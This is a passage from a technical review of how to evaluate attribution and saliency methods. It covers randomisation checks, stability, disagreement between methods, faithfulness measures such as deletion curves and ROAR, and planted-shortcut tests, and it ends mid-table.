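| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Random weight | −2 | 1 | −1.5 | 2 |
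| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −6 | 10 |

The plain gradient equals the weights, so it changes completely. Gradient times input highlights the digit both times, and only the signs and sizes of the scores differ. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. The bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone looking at a heatmap of absolute values, which is Captum's default, would miss this change.

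Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how the tester compares the maps. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as passing, which is true of its signed scores. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map for a medical image classifier still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original map after full randomisation, where 1 means the two maps are proportional. But the overlap between the top tenth of regions fell to 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected by chance. The maps were smooth and had no negative values, so their cosine similarity was high whatever they highlighted.

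LIME and KernelSHAP have a similar problem on images, because the software usually divides the picture into patches before it runs the model. The patch boundaries come from the photograph, so they stay the same when the model is randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that after full randomisation, the maps kept a correlation of about 0.86 on a measure of edges and textures, although the ranking of pixels changed a lot. It makes sense to compare and report signed scores, rankings and the top few features.

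### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the results of these checks depend on the task. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map for the trained model should highlight the digit. A map for an untrained network may reasonably highlight it too, because even random layers respond to the only object in the picture. The two maps would then be similar even if the method worked perfectly.

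They designed tasks in which a correct map should look different. In one, they added a rectangle or circle to some of the digits, then trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a model to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object in their examples, and both produced visibly different maps for random networks.

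This evidence is mainly example pictures, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation's scores sometimes depend on the model. It also makes the test less useful for choosing a method, since both methods passed on the new tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One concerns SSIM, a common measure of image similarity. For matching patches of two maps A and B, it is

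SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean score, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If both maps are unrelated random noise, the expected covariance is zero. With variances of 1 and a C₂ of 0.01, the second factor is then about 0.005. Random noise therefore does extremely well on a test that looks for low similarity. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why gradient methods score well.

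The other problem is that randomising a network from the top leaves its lower layers intact at first. Write the model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the intact part and g is the randomised part. If h ignores a pixel, g can't respond to it, so a faithful explanation gives the pixel a score of zero before and after g is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of an image classifier, features such as the surface of a lake remained irrelevant. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. In one such network, the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have changed only partly.

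Binder and colleagues also compared the methods on an occlusion test, which replaced patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, though it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is better, because occlusion tests have weaknesses too.

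Researchers now run several versions of the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures that draws on work by Hedström and colleagues and by Binder, describes randomising all the weights at once, one layer at a time, or from either end of the network. Starting at the bottom should avoid the problem of intact lower layers, though skip connections can still carry information past a randomised layer.

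*GNN-VIEW* uses five random seeds and also compares each explanation with the input. This comparison is useful because a method that mostly copies the input will produce maps that resemble it whether or not the weights are trained. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism and treats the test as one diagnostic among several, which seems right.

A map clearly fails if it stays the same on a fully randomised network in a task where it should change, and such a map is unsuitable for debugging the model. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. The plain gradient passes, but in the earlier saturation example it gave a score of 0.034 to a feature that accounted for a rise of 0.993.

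### Small changes to the input

The easiest check for a sampling method is to repeat the call with new random seeds, as recommended earlier for choosing the number of samples.

The next check changes the input slightly. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within a distance r of the input:

S = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Suppose a model returns the larger of two numbers. The input is (1.00, 0.99), the baseline is (0, 0) and r is 0.02. Swapping the numbers moves the input by only 0.014 and leaves the output at 1.00.

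| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 1.42 |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.02 |

The first two methods give all the credit to whichever number is larger, so a tiny shift reverses their scores. Shapley values divide the credit almost equally and barely change.

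The gradient is still correct, because the output depends on only the first number at one input and only the second at the other. A high max-sensitivity means that the explanation applies to a very small region. A low max-sensitivity is easy to achieve and can even conflict with usefulness, since a method that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every input would score a perfect zero without explaining anything.

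Sarpong and Commey report that Yeh and colleagues, who introduced max-sensitivity, showed that the two aims are sometimes compatible. Averaging an attribution over nearby inputs lowers its max-sensitivity. Under certain conditions, the averaging doesn't worsen infidelity, which is the mismatch between the scores and the effects of perturbing the input.

Max-sensitivity depends on the radius r and on the scale of the scores. If a developer multiplies a model's logits by ten, the plain gradient's max-sensitivity rises tenfold, although the predicted class stays the same. Dividing by the size of the original attribution makes results easier to compare. Software can't test every input within the radius, so it usually tests a random sample and can miss the largest change.

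A deliberate search for the worst case may find instability that random testing misses. Sarpong and Commey report that Ghorbani and colleagues, among others, made barely visible changes to images that substantially altered the attribution while leaving the prediction nearly the same. The attacks work on several gradient methods because many networks are made of linear pieces, and the gradient can jump from one piece to the next even though the output does not, as in the example above. Researchers have also shown that a model can be built so that its explanations conceal what it relies on.

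Kindermans and colleagues proposed a different check, described in *Unifying VXAI*. The check shifts every input by a constant and adjusts the model so that its outputs stay the same. Any change in the explanation therefore comes from the explanation method.

Changing a temperature column from Celsius to kelvin has the same effect. Suppose a linear model adds half a minute to a predicted bicycle ride for each degree. At 10 °C, gradient times input gives the temperature a score of 5. In kelvin the temperature is 283.15, and the developer lowers the model's constant term to compensate. The predictions are identical, but the score becomes 141.6.

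Integrated Gradients gives the same two scores if its baseline is zero in both units. If the developer also converts the baseline, from 0 °C to 273.15 K, the score stays at 5. The plain gradient is 0.5 in both units. The default baseline therefore causes the problem for Integrated Gradients, and an interface can avoid it by converting the baseline whenever it converts the data.

### When methods disagree

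*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) begins with interviews of 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most judged disagreement by comparing the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the scores themselves were not directly comparable between methods.

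The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The table applies them to the invented film review from earlier. The original record's three largest scores were "superb" (+2.1), "dull" (−1.1) and "but" (+0.4). Suppose a second method returns "superb" (+1.5), "but" (−0.8) and "dull" (−0.6), and ranks the other three words in the same order as the original.

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
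|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three words in common | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share also in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all six words | 0.94 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs in the same order | 0.93 |

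A report that gave only feature agreement would say that the methods agreed completely, although they disagree about whether "but" helped the review.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They increased the number of samples until the scores stabilized, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

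- **Tables.** For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.
- **Text.** For a classifier of news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words in the same position.
- **Images.** LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same large regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

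The median correlation of below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey cite therefore hides a wide range.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in only 7 percent. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33 percent) and a match with their intuition (32 percent). Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, and could lead someone to discard an explanation that revealed a fault in the model.

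The paper also reports that 12 of 14 practitioners (86 percent) had no principled way to resolve disagreements. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb and five had no answer. The other two practitioners used measures such as faithfulness. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, but the responses suggest that an interface shouldn't return several conflicting attributions and leave the user to choose.

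Sarpong and Commey reply that methods that measure different things should give different results. A disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share assumptions, such as the baseline and how they remove features. Krishna's results on tabular data support this. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures the slope of the output, while the second estimates each feature's contribution to it.

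Before anyone reports a disagreement, Sarpong and Commey recommend four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same target score and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps leave it unexplained.

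The phrase "not good" shows a gap in this procedure. Occlusion and Shapley values gave "good" opposite signs, although both used the same target, words and replacements, and neither involved sampling. The difference therefore remains after the first three steps. The second step should also compare which partial inputs each method uses and how it weights them. The user could then learn from the disagreement that the two words interact.

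Agreement between methods needs the same caution. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give identical scores for a linear model, so their agreement there shows only that the scores were calculated correctly.

### Unusual inputs and uncertain scores

Most of the tests above used ordinary photographs, articles and records, so a method that passed them may behave differently on an off-distribution input, such as the shopping list given to the film-review classifier.

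An interface can flag such inputs by comparing their activations with those of training examples. Suppose 99 percent of ordinary test reviews lie within a distance of 4 from their nearest training example, and the shopping list lies at a distance of 9. With a cut-off of 4, the interface returns the shopping list's distance and a warning. About one ordinary review in a hundred will also trigger the warning. The interface can miss an unusual input if the model's activations don't reflect what is unusual about it.

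For removal methods, the interface should also measure how unusual the altered inputs are, since deleting half the words in an ordinary review may make it very unusual. If most of the altered inputs lie beyond the cut-off, the scores depend heavily on how the model handles text unlike its training data.

To find out how much worse explanations are for flagged inputs, developers can measure max-sensitivity and the spread between random seeds separately for flagged and ordinary inputs. If scores are much less stable for flagged inputs, the interface could withhold the attribution or return it with a stronger warning.

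An interval shows how uncertain an individual score is. Slack and colleagues developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and SHAP that model this uncertainty. A simpler interval uses the standard error. In the "not good" example, the Shapley value of "good" is +0.1, and the standard error of its estimate is 0.15 with four random orders and 0.03 with 100. If the estimate equaled the true value, an approximate 95 percent interval would run from −0.19 to +0.39 with four orders and from +0.04 to +0.16 with 100. Only the interval from 100 orders supports the claim that "good" raised the score, because it excludes zero.

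Such an interval covers only sampling error. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline returns the same scores every time, so repeating it would give an interval of zero width, even if another baseline would give very different scores. For the earlier model x₁ × x₂, the score for x₁ was 0.5 with one baseline and 0 with another. An interface could also return that range, labelled as the effect of the baseline, so that readers don't assume a repeatable score would be similar with every reasonable baseline.

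## Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

An attribution can depend on the model and have a low max-sensitivity but still be wrong. A user can test whether it describes the model's behaviour by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the attribution scores imply. If "superb" has the highest attribution score in a film review, removing it should lower the target score more than removing "plot" does.

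Researchers have turned this idea into many measures of faithfulness. Most run the model on altered inputs, but they differ in which features they alter and how they score the results, so the choice of measure can determine which explanation looks best.

### Five common measures

To draw a deletion curve, the software starts with the full input and removes the features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. It records the target score at each step and averages the results:

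deletion = (1/(d + 1)) Σₖ f(x without the top k features), for k from 0 to d.

A good ranking makes the target score fall early, so a low average is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty input, such as a heavily blurred photograph, and restores the features in the same order:

insertion = (1/(d + 1)) Σₖ f(only the top k features).

Here a high average is better. The two curves can disagree when the input repeats evidence. In the earlier review with two copies of "superb", inserting one copy restores the whole score, but deleting one leaves the score unchanged.

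Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same two tests to one selected set of features, R, which is often the k features with the highest scores:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R).

A low sufficiency value is better, despite the measure's name, because it means that the selected features preserve most of the target score. The paper that introduced these two measures also averages them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words, which makes them resemble a few points on a deletion or insertion curve.

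Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It treats the attribution as a prediction of how much the target score will fall when the input changes:

infidelity = average over I of (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²,

where I is the amount subtracted from each feature. If each feature is a switch that is either on or off, the sum is simply the total score of the features switched off.

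For other inputs, the right formula depends on the kind of score. In the earlier model 3a + 10b, with a at 10, removing a lowers the output by 30. Multiplying the plain gradient of 3 by the input of 10 predicts this correctly. Integrated Gradients already scores a at 30, so multiplying by 10 again would predict a fall of 300. The user has to leave out that multiplication, or a correct attribution will appear badly wrong.

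These numbers mean little without a control. Removing the ten highest-scoring words may lower a probability by 0.4, but removing ten random words might lower it just as much.

| Measure | Claim about the model | Better result | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The output depends most on the top-ranked features | Low | Delete in random orders |
| Insertion | The top-ranked features do most to produce the output | High | Insert in random orders |
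| Comprehensiveness | The output depends on the selected features | High | Remove k random features |
| Sufficiency | The selected features are nearly enough for the output | Low | Keep k random features |
| Infidelity | The scores predict the size of each change | Low | Shuffle the scores among the features |

### Three explanations and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first. The model has four features and a target score of 20 when all are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Some pairs of features on their own give these scores:

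| Features present | Target score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

The next table compares three attributions. For infidelity, the software removes one feature at a time. For the other two measures, it selects the two features with the highest scores.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
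|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A has an infidelity of zero because its scores exactly match the effects of the four single removals. But with only features 1 and 2, the model's score is 1, so A's sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. With only features 3 and 4, the model's score is 6, so A's comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14, also the worst.

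The model is fairly ordinary, in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The reversals occur because the features interact. Feature 1 raises the score a lot when the other three are present, but only a little when feature 2 is the only other one present.

The random control, which shuffles the numbers 1 to 4 among the features, has an average infidelity of 24.5. B and C use the same four numbers and score 25.5 and 28, so both are slightly worse than chance on infidelity, although each is the best of the three on another measure.

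### Where the measures differ

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into one number. They reconstruct eight published measures in this form. Changing any of these choices can change the result, as the four-feature model shows.

Suppose we compute infidelity by removing the pairs in the table above instead of single features. A's infidelity rises from 0 to 89.25, because A predicts a 3-point drop from removing features 3 and 4 together when the actual drop is 19. A still has the lowest infidelity, but C (107.25) now ranks ahead of B (113.25).

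Multiplying A's scores by ten raises its infidelity with single removals from 0 to about 3,200. Another measure, faithfulness correlation, gives both the original and the multiplied scores a perfect 1, because it checks only whether larger total scores go with larger falls in the output.

**Combination.** Comprehensiveness ranks A last with two selected features but first with one, because removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12 points. The deletion curve averages the score over every number of removed features. If single features and the empty input score zero, as in the original example, A again ranks first, with an average of 6.8 against 7.8 for C and 8.4 for B. Insertion ranks B first, with 9.2 against 8.6 for C and 8.0 for A.

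In Shanklin and colleagues' view, such measures disagree because they test different claims, not because some of them measure a single underlying quantity inaccurately. An attribution alone doesn't show which claim is meant. Someone might read A as a prediction about single removals, as a ranking, or as a statement that features 1 and 2 matter most, and the right reading depends on the purpose of the explanation. Their view seems right for the four-feature example, where every number is exact and measurement error can't explain the reversals. In practice, some disagreement does come from measurement, for instance when two programs fill the gaps left by removed features differently.

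*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that one attribution can be optimal on ten measures at once, including deletion, insertion and a version of infidelity. But the proof assumes that some attribution's total scores rank all sets of features in the same order as the effects of removing them. No such attribution exists for the four-feature model. To match the effects of removing single features, feature 1 must score more than feature 3, and feature 2 more than feature 4. But features 3 and 4 together must score more than features 1 and 2 together to match the effects of removing pairs.

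Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce attributions, and it had the highest overall faithfulness in their tests on 12 tasks. This shows that a network can learn to do well on the measures, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations are better, because the training rewarded agreement with the effects of removing features and used examples selected by the same ten measures.

Their paper also defines infidelity as a correlation, where higher is better, whereas the original measure is a squared error, where lower is better. If a record contains only "infidelity: 0.8", a reader can't tell whether the explanation is good or bad.

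### When the altered input is the problem

All of these measures assume that the target score falls because information was lost. But a classifier may also fail on a photograph with half its pixels replaced by grey because the image is unlike its training data. An explanation could then look faithful because replacing the pixels it marks as important produces an unfamiliar input.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their classifier was 76.68 percent accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but only 0.5 percent accurate after they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed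 to label the photographs was therefore still there, and most of the first classifier's loss of accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

Their solution, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 50 percent, with the average colour.
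3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with different percentages.

An explanation counts as better if removing the pixels it selects lowers accuracy more. The baselines were removing random pixels and removing pixels chosen by an edge detector, neither of which depends on the model.

They first tried the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though these features were useless, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone, which showed that the ranking was poor.

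On three large collections of photographs, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random selection. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the single estimates it averages. Two variants, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares each gradient before averaging, did far better than random. The work required a lot of computation, with 540 altered datasets and five training runs for each setting.

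### Objections to retraining

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, but the attribution was meant to explain the original one. Suppose the original review classifier relies only on "superb", while the same reviews also contain "acting was a joy". After the researchers remove "superb", a new classifier can learn to stay accurate by using the other phrase. An attribution to "superb" would then score poorly under ROAR, even though it was faithful to the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model is different and that repeated evidence can hide the effect of a removal. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model.

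Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that even this inference can fail. If each input is two random bits and the label always equals the first, an explanation that always ranks the first bit highest gets the best possible ROAR result, because removing that bit leaves a new model with nothing to learn from. Yet the explanation would be the same for any model, including one that used only the second bit. An explanation can therefore do well on ROAR by identifying which parts of the input contain the label, whether or not the model being explained uses them.

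They found a related weakness using real photographs. Blurring an attribution can't add information about the model, since the blur uses only the attribution, but one kind of blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another filter, which merges neighbouring scores, improved it in 74. On ROAD, a variant designed to reduce ROAR's problems, the counts were 78 and 76. Many of the differences were small and the comparisons share datasets, but the direction is consistent.

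The likely reason is that blurred attributions remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels. A network can often reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing region. Song and colleagues demonstrated this on photographs of birds without using any explanation:

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels (%) | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle (%) |
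|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neither way of choosing pixels gives any information about a model. A heatmap made of large patches would therefore score better than a control of random pixels even if the patches were in the wrong places. A fairer control would move the same patches to random positions, or use the heatmap from a different photograph.

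### Keeping the same amount of text

Comparisons between attribution methods can also be unfair because the methods remove different amounts of the input. This is a particular problem for measures that use "soft" removal, which is meant to avoid the strange inputs that result from deleting whole groups of words, such as the ten with the highest scores. The software keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and replaces the embeddings of the rest with zeros. It then measures how much the model's next-token predictions change.

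Let H₀ be the distance they move when all the embeddings are zero. The soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀.

H_keep is the distance when each word is kept with probability sᵢ, and H_remove is the distance when each word is kept with probability 1 − sᵢ. Higher values are better for both, unlike ordinary sufficiency, where lower values are better.

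Huang and Chan point out that when a method's average scores are higher, Soft-NS keeps more words and Soft-NC removes more. An attribution that gives every word a score of 0.9 would therefore do well on both metrics, even though it doesn't distinguish the words that matter from those that don't.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

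where m is the number of words. The table applies this to two invented attributions of a four-word text, with a target of 0.5.

| | Original scores | Expected words kept | α | Corrected scores | Expected words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.36, 0.36 | 2.0 |
| Method 2 | 0.81, 0.36, 0.09, 0.04 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 | 2.0 |

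Both methods now keep two words on average, so a difference in Soft-NS can't come from the number of words kept. The attribution that gave every word 0.9 would now give every word 0.5, which is the same as deleting words at random. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for values of π from 0 to 1 and report the area under the curve. A method that scores well on sufficiency at a low π identifies a few words that are enough to preserve the prediction.

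One paper compared attribution methods on classification and text generation, using Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The paper's own gradient-based method did well on the corrected comprehensiveness measure, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. This is another reason not to expect one method to be best overall.

The correction equalises the number of words but not the information in them, so keeping "superb" still preserves more of a review than keeping "the". The correction also changes the gaps between scores, so the test applies to a reshaped attribution, not quite the recorded one. Zeroed embeddings can still be off-distribution for the model.

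Huang and Chan run one version of the test in which the model recalculates its attention weights for the altered text, and another in which the software holds the weights at their original values. A reader needs to know which version produced a result, because recalculating the weights shows what the model would do with the new text, while fixing them isolates the effect of the words within the original computation.

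### Training the model to expect missing words

Masking words would be a fairer test if the model had learned to handle masks. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) applied this idea to RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text. While fine-tuning it for each task, they left half of the examples intact and masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in each of the others. Unlike ROAR, this method requires only one round of training and tests the model that people will use.

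They tested training with masks on 16 datasets. On average, accuracy on unmasked text did not fall, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks. The benefit was clearest when they masked every word. A model can then do no better than guess the most common class, unless the text's length hints at the answer. Models trained with masks matched the accuracy of that guess, while models with ordinary training did worse, which shows that the masks were misleading them.

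Random masks might still differ from the masks that an explanation selects. Madsen and colleagues therefore compared the model's activations on the selected masks with those on randomly masked validation texts. With ordinary training, a statistical test often flagged the masked inputs as off-distribution. With masked training it rarely did, except on a few datasets where almost every word was masked. The absence of a flag doesn't prove that an input is in-distribution.

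The faithfulness test masks the highest-scoring words, recomputes the attribution, and repeats both steps until no words are left. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the resulting accuracy and the accuracy with random masking. A positive gap means that the words the explanation scored highest were more important than randomly chosen ones.

| Method | Film reviews | Synthetic stories |
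|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, ignoring signs | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, with signs | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, ignoring signs | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, with signs | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion, ignoring signs | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Occlusion, with signs | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Keeping the scores' signs made a large difference for film reviews. With signs, a method can mask only the words that support the correct label, which pushes the model towards the opposite label. Without them, it masks words for and against the label and their effects partly cancel, so comparing signed with unsigned scores is not entirely fair.

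Occlusion also has an advantage because it computes its scores by masking words, as the test does. The last method in the table searches directly for the order that does best on the test. These results show which methods predict the effects of masking, and a user checking a different claim may need a different test. The test also recomputes the attribution at every step, so it evaluates a series of attributions. Someone who wants to assess the single attribution in a record should keep the original ranking throughout.

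### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, applies the same idea to the initial training of a language model. The paper sets two conditions for a faithful attribution.

*Agreement* means that the scores predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance ξ:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

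*Validity* means that the model was trained on inputs with the same kind of change. Otherwise, the change in output may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs, and an explanation's agreement with that change is only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to write by filling in masked words, with the proportion of masks varying from none to all, so masks are a normal part of its input. A word's score is the fall in the output's logit when a mask replaces that word. The scores therefore match the observed effect of masking any one word, but not necessarily the effect of masking several together. In the four-feature example, attribution A exactly matches the effect of removing each feature alone but is wrong by 16 points about removing features 3 and 4 together. Anyone claiming agreement should therefore state which changes the claim covers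 as well as the tolerance.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. If independent tests confirm this, developers could make masking a fair test without giving up much capability. However, the benchmarks don't show whether the model's attributions are accurate for larger changes. The approach also doesn't help users of existing models trained without masks.

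### Testing the measures themselves

A measure of faithfulness can itself be unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues investigated this in 2020 with methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. Psychologists check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results and whether two questionnaires for the same trait agree. If a faithfulness measure ranks LIME above Grad-CAM on one photograph and below it on the next, it can't support a general ranking without many photographs. According to Shanklin and colleagues' summary, the study found that measures for saliency maps do not all capture the same notion of faithfulness.

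MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues released in 2023, tests a measure by disturbing the input or the model by small and large amounts. A small disturbance that leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged should barely change the measure's score, while one that severely disrupts its behaviour should change the score clearly. A measure that always returned 0.5 would pass the first test and fail the second.

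Neither kind of test shows that a measure suits its purpose. In the four-feature example, each measure would return the same numbers every time, but the best-scoring explanation would still depend on the measure. Researchers can also test measures on models with planted shortcuts, where they know what a good explanation should highlight.

Quantus, an open-source library from the same research group as MetaQuantus, lets users run more than 30 measures of faithfulness, stability, dependence on the model and other properties on an attribution. Users don't have to write the measures themselves, but they still have to choose settings such as the replacement value, the number of features to remove at each step and whether to ignore signs.

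Those settings can change the test's result considerably. In the invented film review, "superb" scored +2.1 and "dull" scored −1.1. If the software ranks words by the size of their scores and ignores the signs, it deletes "dull" immediately after "superb", and the positive score will probably go back up. A correct attribution would then get a worse deletion curve.

### Choosing a measure

1. **Write down what the reader will conclude from the explanation.** A developer may want to know which word to change, while a rejected loan applicant needs the main reasons for the decision. Use deletion or comprehensiveness for claims that the model depended on some features, insertion or sufficiency for claims that those features were enough, and infidelity for claims about the size of effects.
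2. **Fix the settings before seeing the results.** These include the target score, the replacement, the number of features to remove and the treatment of signs. If the explanation will show three words, measure the effect of three words.
3. **Check the altered inputs.** Run the earlier distance check on them. If many exceed the cut-off, and the model will be deployed anyway after more training, consider training it with masks. Otherwise, try several replacements and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.
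4. **Run a fair control.** Use the same number of features in similarly shaped groups. If 30 out of 100 random selections do at least as well as the explanation, it offers little evidence of faithfulness.
5. **Test the measure on many inputs.** See whether it ranks the methods consistently, and whether it responds when someone randomises the model's weights.
6. **Report different claims separately.** Averaging infidelity and comprehensiveness would combine a squared error with a fall in the target score, and it would hide any disagreement between them.

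For the four-feature model, attribution A is the one to use for finding the single removal that would lower the score most. Of the three explanations, B is the best for choosing only two features to keep, because its top two preserve 7 of the 20 points. C is the one to use for finding the two features that matter most when removed together, since removing its top two lowers the score by 19.

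## Testing explanations on models whose behaviour is known

With deletion, insertion and similar measures, researchers infer what a model relies on from its response to altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. They can avoid this problem by testing an explanation method on a model when they already know what it relies on, and checking whether the method finds it. Some researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, while others set a network's weights by hand.

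### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted meaningless tokens in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. In the simplest case, the token #0 always means label 0 and #1 always means label 1. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a shortcut and tokens that never occur in the original data.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label to match the tokens, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the training set 20 percent larger.
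3. Train one model on the enlarged set and another of the same kind on the original set.
4. Test both models on new examples that all contain the shortcut.
5. Compute attributions for the first model on these examples, and measure how highly each method ranks the planted tokens.

The fourth step confirms that the model uses the shortcut. Models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7 percent accurate on these examples, while models trained without it were 50 percent accurate, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the text could have predicted the label.

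The researchers also planted two harder shortcuts. In one, #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third token is present. In the other, #0 and #1 are both present, and whichever comes first determines the label. The table gives each method's precision on short film reviews. Precision here is the share of the planted tokens that the method ranks at the top. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older recurrent network.

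| Model | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
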